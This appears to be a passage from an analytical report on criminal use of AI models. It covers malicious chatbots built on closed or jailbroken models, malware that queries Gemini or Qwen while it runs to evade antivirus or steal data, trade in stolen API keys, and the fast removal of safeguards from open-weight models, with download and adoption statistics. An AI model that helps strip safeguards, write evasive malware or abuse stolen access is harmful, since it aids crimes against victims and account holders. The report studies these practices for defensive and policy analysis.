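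Nytheon AI's operators hid which free models they used, and the seller of Xanthorox also hid what his tool ran on. The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that Xanthorox ran on several commercial products, including Google's own Gemini, which the seller had connected to free software for chatting and automated hacking. He had advertised it as a "bespoke, privacy preserving self-hosted AI" that could write malware and phishing campaigns by itself.

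Google found accounts and projects associated with Xanthorox on its own service and disabled them. A company that can see the requests sent to its servers has far better evidence of which model a tool runs on than an outsider questioning the chatbot. The researchers did not say whether Xanthorox kept operating, but it used several products, so losing access to Gemini would not necessarily have ended it.

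Sellers have good reason to claim that their tools run on private models. Customers planning a crime don't want their questions to pass through Google's computers, and sellers can charge more for their own model than for access to someone else's. So advertising will overstate how many tools run on private models.

The same caution applies to KawaiiGPT, a free tool that Unit 42 first identified in July 2025. Its maker claims to have built a custom model, but Unit 42 did not establish whether that was true. One reason for doubt is that KawaiiGPT took Unit 42 less than five minutes to set up on most versions of Linux, which suggests a small program that sends questions to a model elsewhere. In one update to users, its maker also reported his running costs and mentioned work involving "Grok / Claude". If he was adding access to those models, KawaiiGPT is at least partly a wrapper around closed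 models, but the evidence is too thin to classify it that way.

WormGPT 4's developers do not say whether they trained a model, adapted someone else's, or simply found a lasting jailbreak. Unit 42 got it to write a ransom note and a working script for encrypting a victim's files, but many models could do that once they stopped refusing, so the test does not identify the underlying model. The sellers also offered the source code, which might show which it was, as source code did for two of the tools in the Indiana study. Unit 42 does not report having obtained it.

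Sometimes investigators have no AI tool to examine, only code that a model appears to have helped write. The May 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes a program that criminals had planned to use for mass break-ins. It exploited a previously unknown flaw to get around the second login step of a popular administration tool. The code was as tidy as a textbook example and included an invented severity score, so Google's researchers were highly confident that an AI model had helped write it. They did not believe the model was Gemini, but they could not identify it.

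### Malware that queries a model while it runs

Most of the tools so far help a person prepare an attack. Since 2025, researchers have also found malware that sends requests to a language model from the victim's own device and acts on the replies. This malware is closer to an agent than the chatbots are, and its underlying model is easier to identify because the code has to contain the model's name.

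The earliest known case in a live operation used an open-weight model. Malware called LAMEHUG got its commands from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a coding model from Alibaba, according to CERT-UA, the Ukrainian government's computer emergency team (The Hacker News, 2025). Security Affairs' *LameHug* reports that CERT-UA discovered the malware on 10 July 2025 in a phishing campaign against government bodies, and linked it with moderate confidence to APT28, a hacking group that works for the Russian state.

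Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes the same malware under the name PROMPTSTEAL. While disguised as an image generator, the program queried the model for Windows commands to gather system information and copy documents. It then ran the commands and sent the results to the attackers.

LAMEHUG used Qwen through Hugging Face's API, probably with stolen access tokens, so the malware carried no copy of the model and its operators did not have to run one. Hugging Face could revoke a token, much as xAI could close an account, but with Qwen the attackers could then have moved to another host or their own machine and kept the same model. APT28 is also unrepresentative of ordinary criminals because it is state-funded.

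The other programs in Google's reports called Gemini:

- **PROMPTFLUX**, which Google found in early June 2025, was designed to have Gemini rewrite its code so that antivirus programs would not recognise it. One version requested a complete rewrite every hour. The version with the fullest analysis had its self-update function switched off, and Google judged that the malware could not yet compromise a victim's device.
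- **HONESTCUE**, from September 2025, asked Gemini for the source code of a small program that would download and run more malware. Google suspected one person or a small group, still at the proof-of-concept stage.
- **PROMPTSPY**, an Android program that the security company ESET identified first, sent Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite a description of what was on the phone's screen and received instructions on where to tap and swipe.

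Google disabled the resources it had linked to PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSPY. PROMPTSPY's developers had prepared for this by letting its operators send it new API keys remotely, without reinstalling it. Losing one account would therefore have interrupted it, perhaps only briefly.

Of these cases, PROMPTFLUX comes closest to upgrading its model automatically. It requests a model by a name ending in "latest", which Google keeps pointed at the current stable release. Google's researchers observed that this made the malware less likely to break when a model was retired. WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT had no such protection when OpenAI withdrew the Davinci models in January 2024. However, the name was specific to Gemini 1.5 Flash, so it would presumably have delivered revisions of that model, not a later generation. The upgrades also depended on a closed service that could stop at any time.

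The requests were mostly unremarkable. Google's researchers noted that HONESTCUE's instructions to Gemini would not look malicious to someone who didn't know what the program was for, and LAMEHUG's requests resembled routine system administration. Such programs have little need for an uncensored model, because the harm lies in how they use the answers. The availability of uncensored versions, one of the main reasons for criminals to prefer open-weight models, therefore matters less for malware than for chatbots that write phishing emails and ransom notes on request.

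A fourth program, QUIETVAULT, stole passwords and other credentials from software developers and searched for more using whatever AI tools the victim had already installed. The model it ran on therefore varied by victim, and the victim paid for its use.

### The ransomware that came from a university

In August 2025, ESET announced what seemed to be the first AI-powered ransomware, PromptLock. According to ITPro's *Security researchers have just identified what could be the first 'AI-powered' ransomware*, it used gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI had released earlier that month. PromptLock ran the model locally, so there was no account that anyone could close, and used it to write scripts that searched a victim's files, copied some of them and encrypted them.

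ESET learned two days later that PromptLock was a research prototype from New York University, according to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*. Md Raz, a doctoral candidate, and his colleagues had built it to show that a language model could carry out a complete ransomware attack without the attacker needing to know how to code. If criminals had made it, it would have been the fastest adoption of a new open-weight model in this record.

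PromptLock shows that a few capable people can build an attack tool around a new open-weight model within weeks. It is not evidence that criminals do so, and it doesn't belong in a count of criminal tools. The mistake of treating it as criminal malware came to light only because the researchers who built it came forward. An unclaimed prototype in a malware collection could easily be recorded as an early criminal use.

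### How many used closed models

The table lists the tools whose backends researchers have named and the two whose backends remain unknown. It includes the DeepSeek-based agent that broke into a European telecoms provider.

| Tool | Backend | Who identified it, and from what |
|---|---|---|
| WormGPT variant advertised in October 2024 | Mixtral (open-weight) | Simonovich, from its system prompt and answers |
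| WormGPT variant advertised in February 2025 | Grok (closed) | Simonovich, from its system prompt and answers |
| Nytheon AI | Llama, Gemma, Reka Flash and Qwen2 versions (open-weight) | Simonovich, from server data, code and traffic |
| LAMEHUG | Qwen2.5-Coder (open-weight) | CERT-UA and Google, from its code |
| PROMPTFLUX | Gemini 1.5 Flash (closed) | Google, from its code |
| HONESTCUE | Gemini (closed) | Google, from its code |
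| PROMPTSPY | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (closed) | ESET and Google, from its code |
| Xanthorox | several commercial products, including Gemini (closed) | Google, from its own investigation |
| Telecoms attack agent | DeepSeek (open-weight) | Anna Pham of Malbear Labs |
| WormGPT 4 | not disclosed | nobody |
| KawaiiGPT | "custom" model, according to its maker | nobody |

Of the nine tools with a known backend, five (56 per cent) used closed models. We don't know what WormGPT 4 and KawaiiGPT ran on, so the share for all eleven tools could be anywhere from 45 to 64 per cent. If we exclude the state-backed LAMEHUG and the two experimental programs, PROMPTFLUX and HONESTCUE, three of the remaining six tools with a known backend used closed models.

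In the Indiana study the share was eight out of nine. Criminals may well be moving to open-weight models, which have become much better since 2023, but the difference between the two sets of cases is weak evidence of that. The Indiana researchers searched forums systematically and tried to obtain everything they found, whereas the newer cases are the ones that security companies happened to investigate and chose to publish. Adding or removing a few cases would change the result.

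The result also depends heavily on Google's reports, which contain four of the five closed-model cases, all involving Gemini. Only one of the other five tools used a closed model. Google can monitor its own servers for abuse of Gemini, but the developer of an open-weight model can't monitor a copy that a criminal has downloaded. The true share of open-weight tools could therefore be much higher than the share in the table.

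The count is also biased in the other direction, because it covers tools that somebody built or sold and leaves out people who type their requests into an ordinary chatbot. Google's reports contain many examples of hackers doing this with Gemini, often by pretending to be students or contestants in a hacking competition. Counting users instead of tools would probably give closed models a larger share.

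Criminals do depend on models that others make, as the comparison with rogue agents assumes. None of the identified tools ran on a model that criminals had trained from scratch, and Google's researchers found that criminals "struggle to develop custom models". But criminals depend on open-weight models much less than the comparison requires, because they can still use closed ones.

By 2026, criminals were buying and selling that access. Google's February report describes attackers breaking into poorly secured AI software to steal API keys and resell them. The May report also describes services that register accounts automatically and exploit free trials, so a customer who loses one account can move to the next. In September, *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that attackers were still stealing access to paid AI services, along with cloud computing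 resources. Any single account is easy to close, but a criminal with a supply of them can keep using the best closed models and may have little reason to pay attention when a better open-weight model comes out.

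## How do new open-weight models reach criminal users?

Criminals who want an uncensored open-weight model rarely have to make one. The operators of Nytheon AI, for example, downloaded theirs from Hugging Face. Other people usually do most of the work of turning a developer's release into a criminal tool. One person removes the model's safeguards, another compresses it to run on ordinary hardware, a registry makes it easy to install, and somebody builds an application on it. The people who do the early steps mostly work in public, and many are hobbyists with no known link to crime.

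### From release to application

Removing safeguards used to take expertise. An automated tool can now do it in as little as a few minutes, according to WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a report by the American broadcaster NPR. The resulting models still refuse some requests. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) tested 20 modified models and a few unmodified ones with 50 unsafe requests. The modified models complied with 80 per cent of the requests on average, and the unmodified ones with 19 per cent. Removing safeguards can also make a model, especially a very large one, worse at other tasks, according to Adam Hadley of Tech Against Terrorism in CTC Sentinel (2026).

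Compression matters because a model has to fit in a computer's memory. The space it needs is roughly

memory in gigabytes ≈ parameters in billions × bits per parameter ÷ 8.

A model with 27 billion parameters takes about 54 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits per parameter, which is too much for a gaming computer's graphics card. At 4 bits it takes about 13.5 gigabytes, and a good card can hold it. Rounding the parameters this way costs some accuracy, but usually not enough to matter to a hobbyist or a fraudster. More than half of the 8,608 uncensored model repositories that Sokhansanj found on Hugging Face used a file format meant for consumer hardware. (A repository is a page that holds a model's files.)

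A registry is a catalogue of ready-to-run models, with software that downloads and starts them. Application developers who use one don't have to choose a file format or settings. They then add an interface and instructions, much as the makers of wrappers do with closed models. One person published a hacking assistant and a malware generator, both based on an uncensored version of Mixtral, without changing the model further. Others connect such models to Telegram, where customers with no technical knowledge can use them.

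Criminals can also skip some of these steps. NPR describes a cybercrime forum where a user who wanted to make scam calls with AI asked how to get around a model's safeguards. Another user recommended the automated removal tool.

### The hobbyists in the middle

Most of the accounts that publish uncensored models seem to belong to individuals or small teams, judging by their names. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) gives a similar picture of the whole supply chain. It found at least 1,055 accounts that produce uncensored models and at least 1,011 that repackage other people's. Only 24 per cent of the producers also repackage. Nobody seems to coordinate the two groups, since the repackagers take what the producers have published.

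Uncensored models come from many producers, 61 per cent of whom published only one. Repackaging is much more concentrated, with three accounts making 52 per cent of all compressed copies. A student runs one of these accounts, and uncensored models are a small part of its more than 26,000 conversions. The largest account has about 3,000 discussions with users and takes public requests, so users partly decide which models it compresses.

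Their motives vary. The developer of the automated tool told NPR that a very small group of companies should not decide what is acceptable, and that criminals use AI models because models are tools. Security researchers also want models that will imitate an attacker. A commercial AI service paid a well-known producer to make an uncensored version of a Mistral AI model, and community accounts then made 73 compressed copies of it. 10a Labs found 77 projects that used the company's service or the uncensored model, including at least one imitation of WormGPT.

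### How fast the supply has grown

To count uncensored models, 10a Labs searched Hugging Face for keywords, some of them Chinese and Japanese, and collected everything that 15 prolific producers had published, which gave 17,727 repositories. OpenAI's GPT-5 sorted them and rejected about 30 per cent as irrelevant. The rest, dated from January 2024 to early March 2026, included 3,471 original uncensored models and 8,164 compressed copies, an average of 2.4 copies for each original.

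Few models are close to that average. Other accounts made about 1,800 compressed copies of one producer's 192 models, or more than nine per model. Without that producer, the average falls to about 1.9.

Producers released about 89 originals a month in the 22 months before the automated tool appeared in late 2025, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. The tool accounted for 55.5 per cent of originals in November, its first month, and 54 per cent in the first quarter of 2026.

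The tool probably doesn't explain the whole increase. If it made about 55 per cent of the 338 originals a month, people using other methods made roughly 150, well above the earlier average of 89. The monthly number may already have been growing, which an average over 22 months would hide. But 10a Labs couldn't identify the method used for many of the originals, and some of those may also have come from the tool.

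Versions of Chinese models made up 1 per cent of new uncensored models in the first quarter of 2024 and 55 per cent in the second quarter of 2025. Their share has since stayed between 43 and 51 per cent. Most are versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, which 10a Labs thinks producers choose because they are widely available, not because they are Chinese. Sokhansanj also found that Qwen's share of uncensored repositories rose from 16.6 per cent before March 2025 to 32.1 per cent afterwards. So the supply of uncensored models follows developers' releases, at least over a year or so.

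The supply chain mainly carries the smaller versions of new open-weight models. In the 10a Labs data, 41 per cent of repositories held models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, which run on laptops and ordinary graphics cards. A developer's largest and most capable model may never reach the people who use this supply chain.

All of these figures depend on a single AI classifier, GPT-5. 10a Labs did not check a sample of its decisions by hand or measure its error rate. A steady error rate would distort the totals more than the trends. The study also covers only Hugging Face and the public part of GitHub, the main site for sharing code, so it would miss modified models that criminals kept private.

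### How many uncensored models are there?

An earlier study, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), identified a much larger number, 11,598 uncensored models on Hugging Face by July 2025. Its lead author also led the Indiana University study of the criminal tools of 2023.

Testing hundreds of thousands of models one by one was impractical, so the team inferred each model's status from its relatives. They gathered 17,104 likely candidates and 1,309 training datasets, and linked each one to whatever it came from. A model might be a compressed copy of another, a blend of several, or the product of further training on a dataset with all refusals deleted. They then trained a neural network on 2,436 models and 171 datasets whose status they had already determined from the descriptions. For each model *v* it computes

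*h*′ᵥ = Σ αᵥᵤ *W* *h*ᵤ, summed over the neighbours *u* of *v*,

where *h*ᵤ is a list of numbers that represents what is known about a neighbour, *W* is a table of values learned in training, and the weights αᵥᵤ, which add up to 1, determine how much each neighbour counts. From the result the network estimates whether the model is uncensored.

The network classified about 99 per cent of the labelled models correctly in cross-validation. But the team had labelled those models because their descriptions made their status clear, and the method is most useful for models whose descriptions don't. The researchers also sent 55 harmful requests to each of 84 models that the network had marked as uncensored, and judged all 84 to be uncensored. On average, these models complied with 69 per cent of the requests, compared with 23 per cent for 22 censored models.

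The total includes base models, such as GPT-J and the first version of Mistral 7B, which developers publish before training them to refuse anything. That version of Mistral 7B tops the study's download list with about 20 million downloads. Nobody removed safeguards from these models, so the total overstates how many models people have deliberately stripped of them. Many of the people who downloaded the base models were surely doing ordinary research or building ordinary products.

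The earliest dates in Lin and colleagues' study are also unreliable. They write that the first 36 uncensored models, including GPT-J, appeared on 2 March 2022, but EleutherAI had released GPT-J the year before. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of two million models, reports that Hugging Face began recording creation dates on that day and gave the same date to every older model. An adoption lag for GPT-J calculated from the recorded date would be months too short.

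The counts differ mostly because researchers counted different things:

| Source | Counted up to | Number | What the number includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | 11,598 | compressed copies (about three quarters of the total) and base models that never had safeguards |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | 8,608 | repositories that match keywords, among them "roleplay", and compressed copies |
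| 10a Labs | March 2026 | 3,471 | originals only, with another 8,164 compressed copies |
| WYSU | May 2026 | over 6,000 | models that carry the label of one removal method, up from about 600 in 2024 |

### What happens after a takedown

The argument for passive upgrading assumes that somebody keeps a copy of each good model, and uncensored models easily meet that condition. By mid-2025, a third of the models that Lin and colleagues had identified were also available on at least one of five platforms besides Hugging Face, mostly on two Chinese ones. Removing a model from Hugging Face doesn't remove those copies.

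Hugging Face has rarely tried to keep models without safeguards off its site, and its moderators act mainly on complaints from users. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported in November that the site had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks while many others remained. In July, the site hosted more than 6,500 models whose labels indicated that they lacked safeguards.

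After 10a Labs finished collecting data, the account that had made the second-largest number of compressed copies (936) disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models. It is unclear whether Hugging Face closed the account or its owner deleted it. 10a Labs says the copies still exist elsewhere but doesn't say how many. The original models were on other people's pages, so anybody could compress them again.

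Since three accounts make half of the compressed copies, 10a Labs suggests that acting against repackagers would do more than acting against producers. That seems right for a few weeks or months, but repackaging is partly automated and needs little skill, so other people would probably take it over if users kept asking for the models.

### Applications use what is easy to install

Tools don't necessarily use the newest uncensored models, even though many are available. 10a Labs searched GitHub and found 1,643 applications that include, recommend or default to an uncensored model. GPT-5 classed 411 of them, or 25 per cent, as explicitly malicious, meaning their makers designed them for hacking, fraud, malware or content that depends on the lack of safeguards. The other 75 per cent could serve legitimate or malicious purposes. General chatbots were the largest group, at 37 per cent, and cybersecurity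 tools made up 16 per cent. Few of the applications had many users, judging by their combined total of about 11,600 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like.

About 30 per cent of the applications (499) use a single family of uncensored models, which includes versions of Mixtral from the end of 2023. 10a Labs says the family is popular mainly because it is listed in one registry, where a developer can add it to an application with a single command. The documentation for 43 per cent of the applications mentions that registry, while the documentation for only 14 per cent mentions downloading directly from Hugging Face.

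The timing supports the same explanation. Developers created about 30 such applications a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The increase began in mid-2025, as the registry matured and before the automated tool flooded Hugging Face with new models. But AI coding assistants also improved quickly in 2025 and made it easier to publish software of every kind, which may explain the increase instead. 10a Labs did not compare this growth with growth in applications built on ordinary models.

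The 30 per cent figure also has two weaknesses as evidence that developers prefer old models. First, the family includes newer models, and 10a Labs doesn't say which versions the applications use. Second, an application with no users counts as much as a popular one. Another producer, who works mostly from Chinese models, supplies only 109 applications (7 per cent of the total), but those have 4,264 stars (about 37 per cent). The most-starred projects may well run on more recent models than the typical project does.

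Web services that offer uncensored chat also tend to use older models. Lin and colleagues examined websites that advertised such chat and identified the models behind them from network traffic, settings pages and user discussions. They confirmed that 52 services used uncensored open-weight models. The most common was a 13-billion-parameter derivative of Llama 2 from 2023, which 18 of the services offered. By the time the researchers finished collecting data in July 2025, several generations of better open-weight models had come out.

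But 37 of the 52 services offered erotic role-play, and only ten helped with hacking or malicious code. The Llama 2 derivative was good at role-play and storytelling, which don't obviously need the latest model, so it may have lasted because customers liked it. Most of the services also offered more than one model. One role-play service with more than 14,000 active users ran its basic chat on uncensored models and let customers on more expensive subscriptions use GPT-4 and DeepSeek R1, which had come out only in January 2025. A service like that can adopt new models quickly while still using old ones.

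Evidence from criminal forums is scarcer but more directly relevant. The researchers searched 16,106 listings on three underground forums for the names of uncensored models and found 32 relevant ones. Twenty advertised applications, including WormGPT and another tool, both said to run on GPT-J. In the other twelve, experienced users explained how to build a free substitute for such applications on one's own computer and recommended a total of 60 models.

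One of these guides, which Lin and colleagues date to 2024, recommended four uncensored models of at most 13 billion parameters. Two were based on model families released in the first half of 2023 and two on models released that December, so the writer was following new releases but still recommending older models. The guide doesn't show that anyone followed its advice, and twelve guides are too few to tell reliably how old the models in actual use were.

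### How soon does an uncensored version appear?

Neither 10a Labs nor Lin and colleagues measured the time from a model's release to its first uncensored version. Both had much of the necessary data, including a publication date for nearly every repository and usually the name of the original model. Sokhansanj found that output jumped after major releases and inferred that established groups quickly adapt new models. But his monthly totals can't show a delay of a few days, and he dates Qwen2's release to mid-2023, a year too early.

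Few cases have exact dates for every step. The clearest is in EnGenious' *Qwen 3.8 Launched Friday. By Monday, It Had No Guardrails Left* (2026). Alibaba released Qwen3.8-27B on Friday 14 August 2026. An independent user published an uncensored version the next day, and a compressed version for home computers followed on Sunday. By Monday the uncensored model had 4,285 downloads. Its maker reported that its refusal rate on one test had fallen from 99 per cent to zero, while its general ability had changed by no more than 1.3 percentage points.

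EnGenious sells audits of AI systems, so it has a reason to make the threat sound urgent. It presumably chose this model because the turnaround was so quick, and the maker of the uncensored version did the testing. The company's claim that somebody usually publishes an uncensored version within a week rests on no data. Still, Hadley also writes in CTC Sentinel that large open-weight models have lost their safeguards within days of release. And one producer in the 10a Labs study used the automated tool on 72 model families in 79 days, nearly one a day, though some of those models may have been old.

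So for a popular model of moderate size, a few days is a reasonable estimate for the first steps, and most of the delay before criminal use must come later. That estimate doesn't apply to the largest models. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a study of open-weight releases, points out that fewer people can use a model than its published weights suggest, because users also need memory, processors and people to set it up. The Chinese company Moonshot AI opened its model Kimi K3 to paying users on 16 July 2026 and published the weights eleven days later. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and would need about 1,400 gigabytes of memory even at 4 bits per parameter. Hadley noted in July that nobody outside the company knew whether Kimi K3's safeguards could be removed, although researchers had removed them from an earlier Kimi model with a trillion parameters.

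A criminal without such hardware needs someone else to run the model. This was hard to arrange in October 2025, since Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among the 529 on a large marketplace for hosted models. By September 2026 a start-up was selling access, through a web page and an API, to an uncensored version of GLM-5.3, a recent model and one of the strongest with open weights. SC Media, summarising a TechCrunch report, wrote that the company had no robust identity checks yet. The company can, however, close customers' accounts, as xAI or Google can.

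## How long do criminals take to adopt a new open-weight model?

Hobbyists can strip the safeguards from a popular new model within days, but criminals don't necessarily start using it that soon. The adoption delays we can calculate from researchers' dates range from one day to two years. The shortest were for people who used other people's accounts to access a model on its developer's servers. For downloaded models, most dates show only that some criminal had started using the model by then.

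### The parts of the delay

Up to five things happen between a developer's release of a model and a public report of its criminal use. Somebody publishes an uncensored version, somebody packages it for easy installation, a criminal first uses it, a seller advertises a tool built on it, and a researcher writes about the tool. Call the date of release *R* and the dates of the five later events *U*, *P*, *F*, *A* and *Q*. The adoption lag is *F* − *R*, but outsiders rarely know *F*. What they can usually calculate is

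*A* − *R* = (*U* − *R*) + (*P* − *U*) + (*F* − *P*) + (*A* − *F*).

A seller normally has a tool working before advertising it, so *A* − *F* is zero or more, and the advert date gives only an upper limit on the lag. Counting to the report date instead adds *Q* − *A*, which measures how fast researchers work.

Mistral AI released the first Mixtral in December 2023, and uncensored versions were available by the end of that month. The seller of a WormGPT variant that ran on Mixtral advertised it on 26 October 2024, about ten months after the release. Simonovich published his findings on 17 June 2025, 234 days after the advert. Counting from release to publication would give 18 months, which overstates the criminals' delay by almost eight months.

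Removing the safeguards took at most three weeks of the ten months. Nobody knows what happened in the rest of that time. The seller may have used Mixtral privately since January, or picked it up a week before posting the advert. Simonovich's tests are evidence only that the tool ran on Mixtral by June 2025, so the safe upper limit on the adoption time is 18 months.

WormGPT is the only case with a date for when development began. Its creator reportedly started in February 2023, four months before the launch. If he used GPT-J from the beginning, he adopted it 20 months after its release, rather than the 24 months we get by counting to the launch.

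### The dated cases

The table gives the number of calendar months from a model's release to the earliest evidence of criminal use. "At most" means that this evidence is a researcher's test, discovery or report, so the tool must have been running earlier.

| Model and release | Earliest evidence of criminal use | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, June 2021 | WormGPT's launch advert, June 2023 | 24 months |
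| Llama 2, July 2023 | FreedomGPT, tested by October 2023 | at most 3 months |
| Mixtral 8x7B, December 2023 | WormGPT variant, advert of October 2024 | 10 months |
| Mixtral 8x22B, April 2024 (if the variant used this one) | the same advert | 6 months |
| Qwen2, June 2024 | Nytheon AI, report of June 2025 | at most 12 months |
| Llama 3.2, September 2024 | Nytheon AI, report of June 2025 | at most 9 months |
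| Gemma 3 and Reka Flash 3, March 2025 | Nytheon AI, report of June 2025 | at most 3 months |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, November 2024 | LAMEHUG, discovered in July 2025 | at most 8 months |

Even if WormGPT's seller told the truth about using GPT-J, the 24-month lag is a poor measure of how quickly interested sellers adopt a new model. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, 17 months after GPT-J came out, and the first advert that Lin and colleagues found for a criminal chatbot dates from April 2023. For most of the two years there was hardly any market for such a product, so the lag mostly reflects when sellers became interested in language models.

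FreedomGPT, the three-month case, was running on a version of Llama 2 when the researchers tested it in September or October 2023, only a few months after WormGPT launched on a two-year-old model. The shorter lag does not mean that criminals became eight times faster over the summer. The two tools had different makers who chose different models, and WormGPT's seller had started before Llama 2 existed.

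Four of the eight models in the table, counting the two Mixtrals as one, come from Nytheon AI. Cato Networks (2025) published its report on the site on 11 June 2025, three months after Google released Gemma 3. The true delay was probably shorter, because the site's software matched versions from April. But the operators also offered a version of Qwen2 that was a year old. According to SC Media, their largest Llama model was an uncensored mixture that a hobbyist had made for fiction and role-play. An operator who chooses among hobbyists' models this way gets some new ones and some old ones, depending on what has been adapted for each job.

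The delays show no clear trend. In order of the evidence, they are 24, 3 and 10 months, then 3 to 12 months for Nytheon AI, then 8. Two free chatbots on FlowGPT would add a delay of at most seven months, because in September 2023 they ran on a descendant of the first Llama, which Meta had released in February. But FlowGPT's owners decided when to offer that model, so the delay partly reflects their choice.

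The table has no row for 2026. The agent that attacked the telecoms provider ran on a DeepSeek model, but DeepSeek has released a series of models over several years, and calculating the lag requires knowing which one the agent used. WormGPT 4 has no row either, because nobody has identified its underlying model.

### One day, with somebody else's key

The fastest cases come from a trade called LLMjacking, in which people steal a paying customer's credentials and run up AI usage on that customer's bill. The operators usually put the stolen keys behind a proxy, a server that takes requests from many users and forwards each one to an AI company using one of the keys. The security company Sysdig discovered the practice in May 2024 and has followed it since.

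DeepSeek released its model V3 on 26 December 2024. Sysdig's *LLMjacking targets DeepSeek* (2025) reports that one of these proxies supported it within a few days. DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025, and the maintainer of that version of the proxy software added R1 the next day. By the time Sysdig published, on 7 February, several proxies held DeepSeek keys, including one with 55, and users were starting to use them.

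The proxy's maintainer only had to make the software recognise a new model on DeepSeek's own service, so nobody in this trade had to wait for an uncensored version or a compressed copy. Few criminals could have run V3 or R1 at home, because each has 671 billion parameters and would need about 335 gigabytes of memory even at 4 bits per parameter.

This makes the DeepSeek cases weak evidence about downloaded models. The weights were public, but the proxies did not use them, and DeepSeek could cancel a key just as xAI could close an account. Adding support for a model is also only the first step towards using it. The firm evidence of use is Sysdig's report, which came 18 days after R1's release and 43 days after V3's.

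Many of the customers wanted the models for purposes other than fraud or hacking. Sysdig describes communities on 4chan and Discord that used them for sexual content and role-play. These customers count as criminals because they used stolen access, and they were willing to pay for it. One proxy charged $30 for 30 days. Sysdig valued the usage in a snapshot of four and a half days at almost $50,000.

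Even there, most use did not go to the newest model. Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released in March 2024, accounted for 866 million of the proxy's 2.2 billion tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), or 39 per cent. OpenAI's much newer o1 accounted for under 0.2 per cent. Customers paid a flat fee, so price can't explain the difference, though few of the stolen keys may have given access to o1. An operator can therefore offer a model on its second day while customers still mostly use older ones.

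### The models on exposed servers

Slow adoption is harder to measure, because people who keep using an old model give nobody anything to report. The best large survey covers mostly people who are not criminals. Ollama is a free program for running open-weight models on one's own machine, and a careless setting can leave it open to anybody on the internet. SentinelOne's research team, SentinelLABS, and the internet-scanning company Censys searched for exposed machines over 293 days and found 175,108 in 130 countries, according to SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers*. A little over 30 per cent were in China (The Hacker News, 2026).

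Criminals can send requests to these machines at the owner's expense. Reuters lists hacking, fraud and the theft of personal data among the possible uses. Far fewer machines are available at any moment than the total suggests, since 36 per cent appeared in only one scan and about 23,000 accounted for most of the observations. Censys' *Ollama Drama* reports a separate count of 10,600.

SentinelOne gives the families of models on the machines, but not the exact versions or installation dates. Llama ranked first, Qwen2 second and Gemma 2 third, whether the researchers counted machines, observations or days online. The matching rankings don't show that owners kept the same models through the year.

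Still, the ranking gives some evidence about the age of the models in use. Google replaced Gemma 2 with Gemma 3 in March 2025, and Alibaba replaced the Qwen2 line with Qwen3 in April. The scans ran from about March to December, so two of the three leading families had free successors for most of that time. However, the totals combine all 293 days, which favours families that were already common at the start.

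Other figures suggest that many owners do keep up. About 26 per cent of the machines had a model that reasons step by step before answering. Such open-weight models hardly existed before the end of 2024, so at least a quarter of the owners had installed a model no more than about a year old. The average number of models per observation also rose from three in March to four in the autumn, apparently because owners added new models without deleting the old ones. Counting installed models doesn't show which ones the owners use.

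Only 201 machines, about 0.1 per cent of those surveyed, openly used a standard set of instructions that switched off a model's safeguards. SentinelOne treats that figure as a lower bound. The rest of the survey is evidence about hobbyists, students and companies. Their habits may resemble those of fraudsters with little interest in AI, but nobody has compared the two groups.

Old models also remain the easiest to find. Cisco Talos' *Cybercriminal abuse of large language models* gives a version of Llama 2, a model family released in 2023, as its example of an uncensored model that Ollama users can download and run.

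An old model in use doesn't necessarily mean a slow adopter. Suppose an operator adopts a model *d* months after its release and replaces it every *g* months with another that is *d* months old. The age of the model in use then runs from *d* to *d* + *g*, with an average of

*d* + *g* / 2.

An operator who adopts a model one month after its release but switches models only every two years will be running a model that is 13 months old on average. In July 2025, the most common backend among uncensored web services was still a Llama 2 derivative that was about two years old. Its users may have adopted it within weeks of its release and not replaced it since. For judging how capable criminals' models are, their age matters more than the delay before adoption, and it depends mostly on how often people replace a model that works.

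### Has any single operator upgraded?

In most of the dated cases, someone was choosing a model for a new tool. Passive upgrading requires someone to move a working tool to a better model, and the record contains very few possible examples.

One is Muah.AI, the role-play service whose paying customers could choose GPT-4 or DeepSeek R1. Its basic chat offered two uncensored open-weight models, named "LLMv1 (NSFW)" and "LLMv2 (NSFW)". In their later study of uncensored models, Lin and colleagues learned from users' discussions on the chat platform Discord that the first was a version of Mistral 7B and the second a version of Llama 3 8B. They thought the operator had renamed the models to hide where they came from.

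The numbering suggests that the second model followed the first, but neither is dated. The versions involved are built on base models that Mistral AI and Meta released less than a month apart, in March and April 2024, so if the operator did move from one to the other, the step was small. The operator was also still offering both, and so may have added the second model without replacing the first, as the owners of the exposed servers seem to do.

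Better, though indirect, evidence suggests that Muah.AI had changed its backend. The researchers counted 183 accounts whose owners reported paying for membership since September 2023. Neither open-weight model existed that year, so if even a few of those people were paying in 2023, the service must have run on something else first, possibly a closed model. Muah.AI had also added DeepSeek R1 by July 2025, at most six months after its release, but its basic chat was by then running on models more than a year old. The operator seems to have kept up with new releases where customers paid extra for them.

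The maintainer of the stolen-key proxy is a clearer case, with public dates. They added the open-weight model V3 within days of its release. When R1, also open-weight, came out less than a month later, they added it the next day. But each addition was a small software change, the models ran on DeepSeek's machines, and the proxy kept all the models it already offered.

Neither case involves a tool for fraud or hacking whose operator replaced one downloaded model with a better one. The best evidence on such tools suggests that operators don't replace their models, since three of the services in the Indiana study shut down when OpenAI retired the models they used. In the spring of 2025, Nytheon AI's operators had a mixture of old and new models, as one would expect if they added models as they appeared, but a single look at the site can't establish the order in which they added them.

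### What distorts the figures
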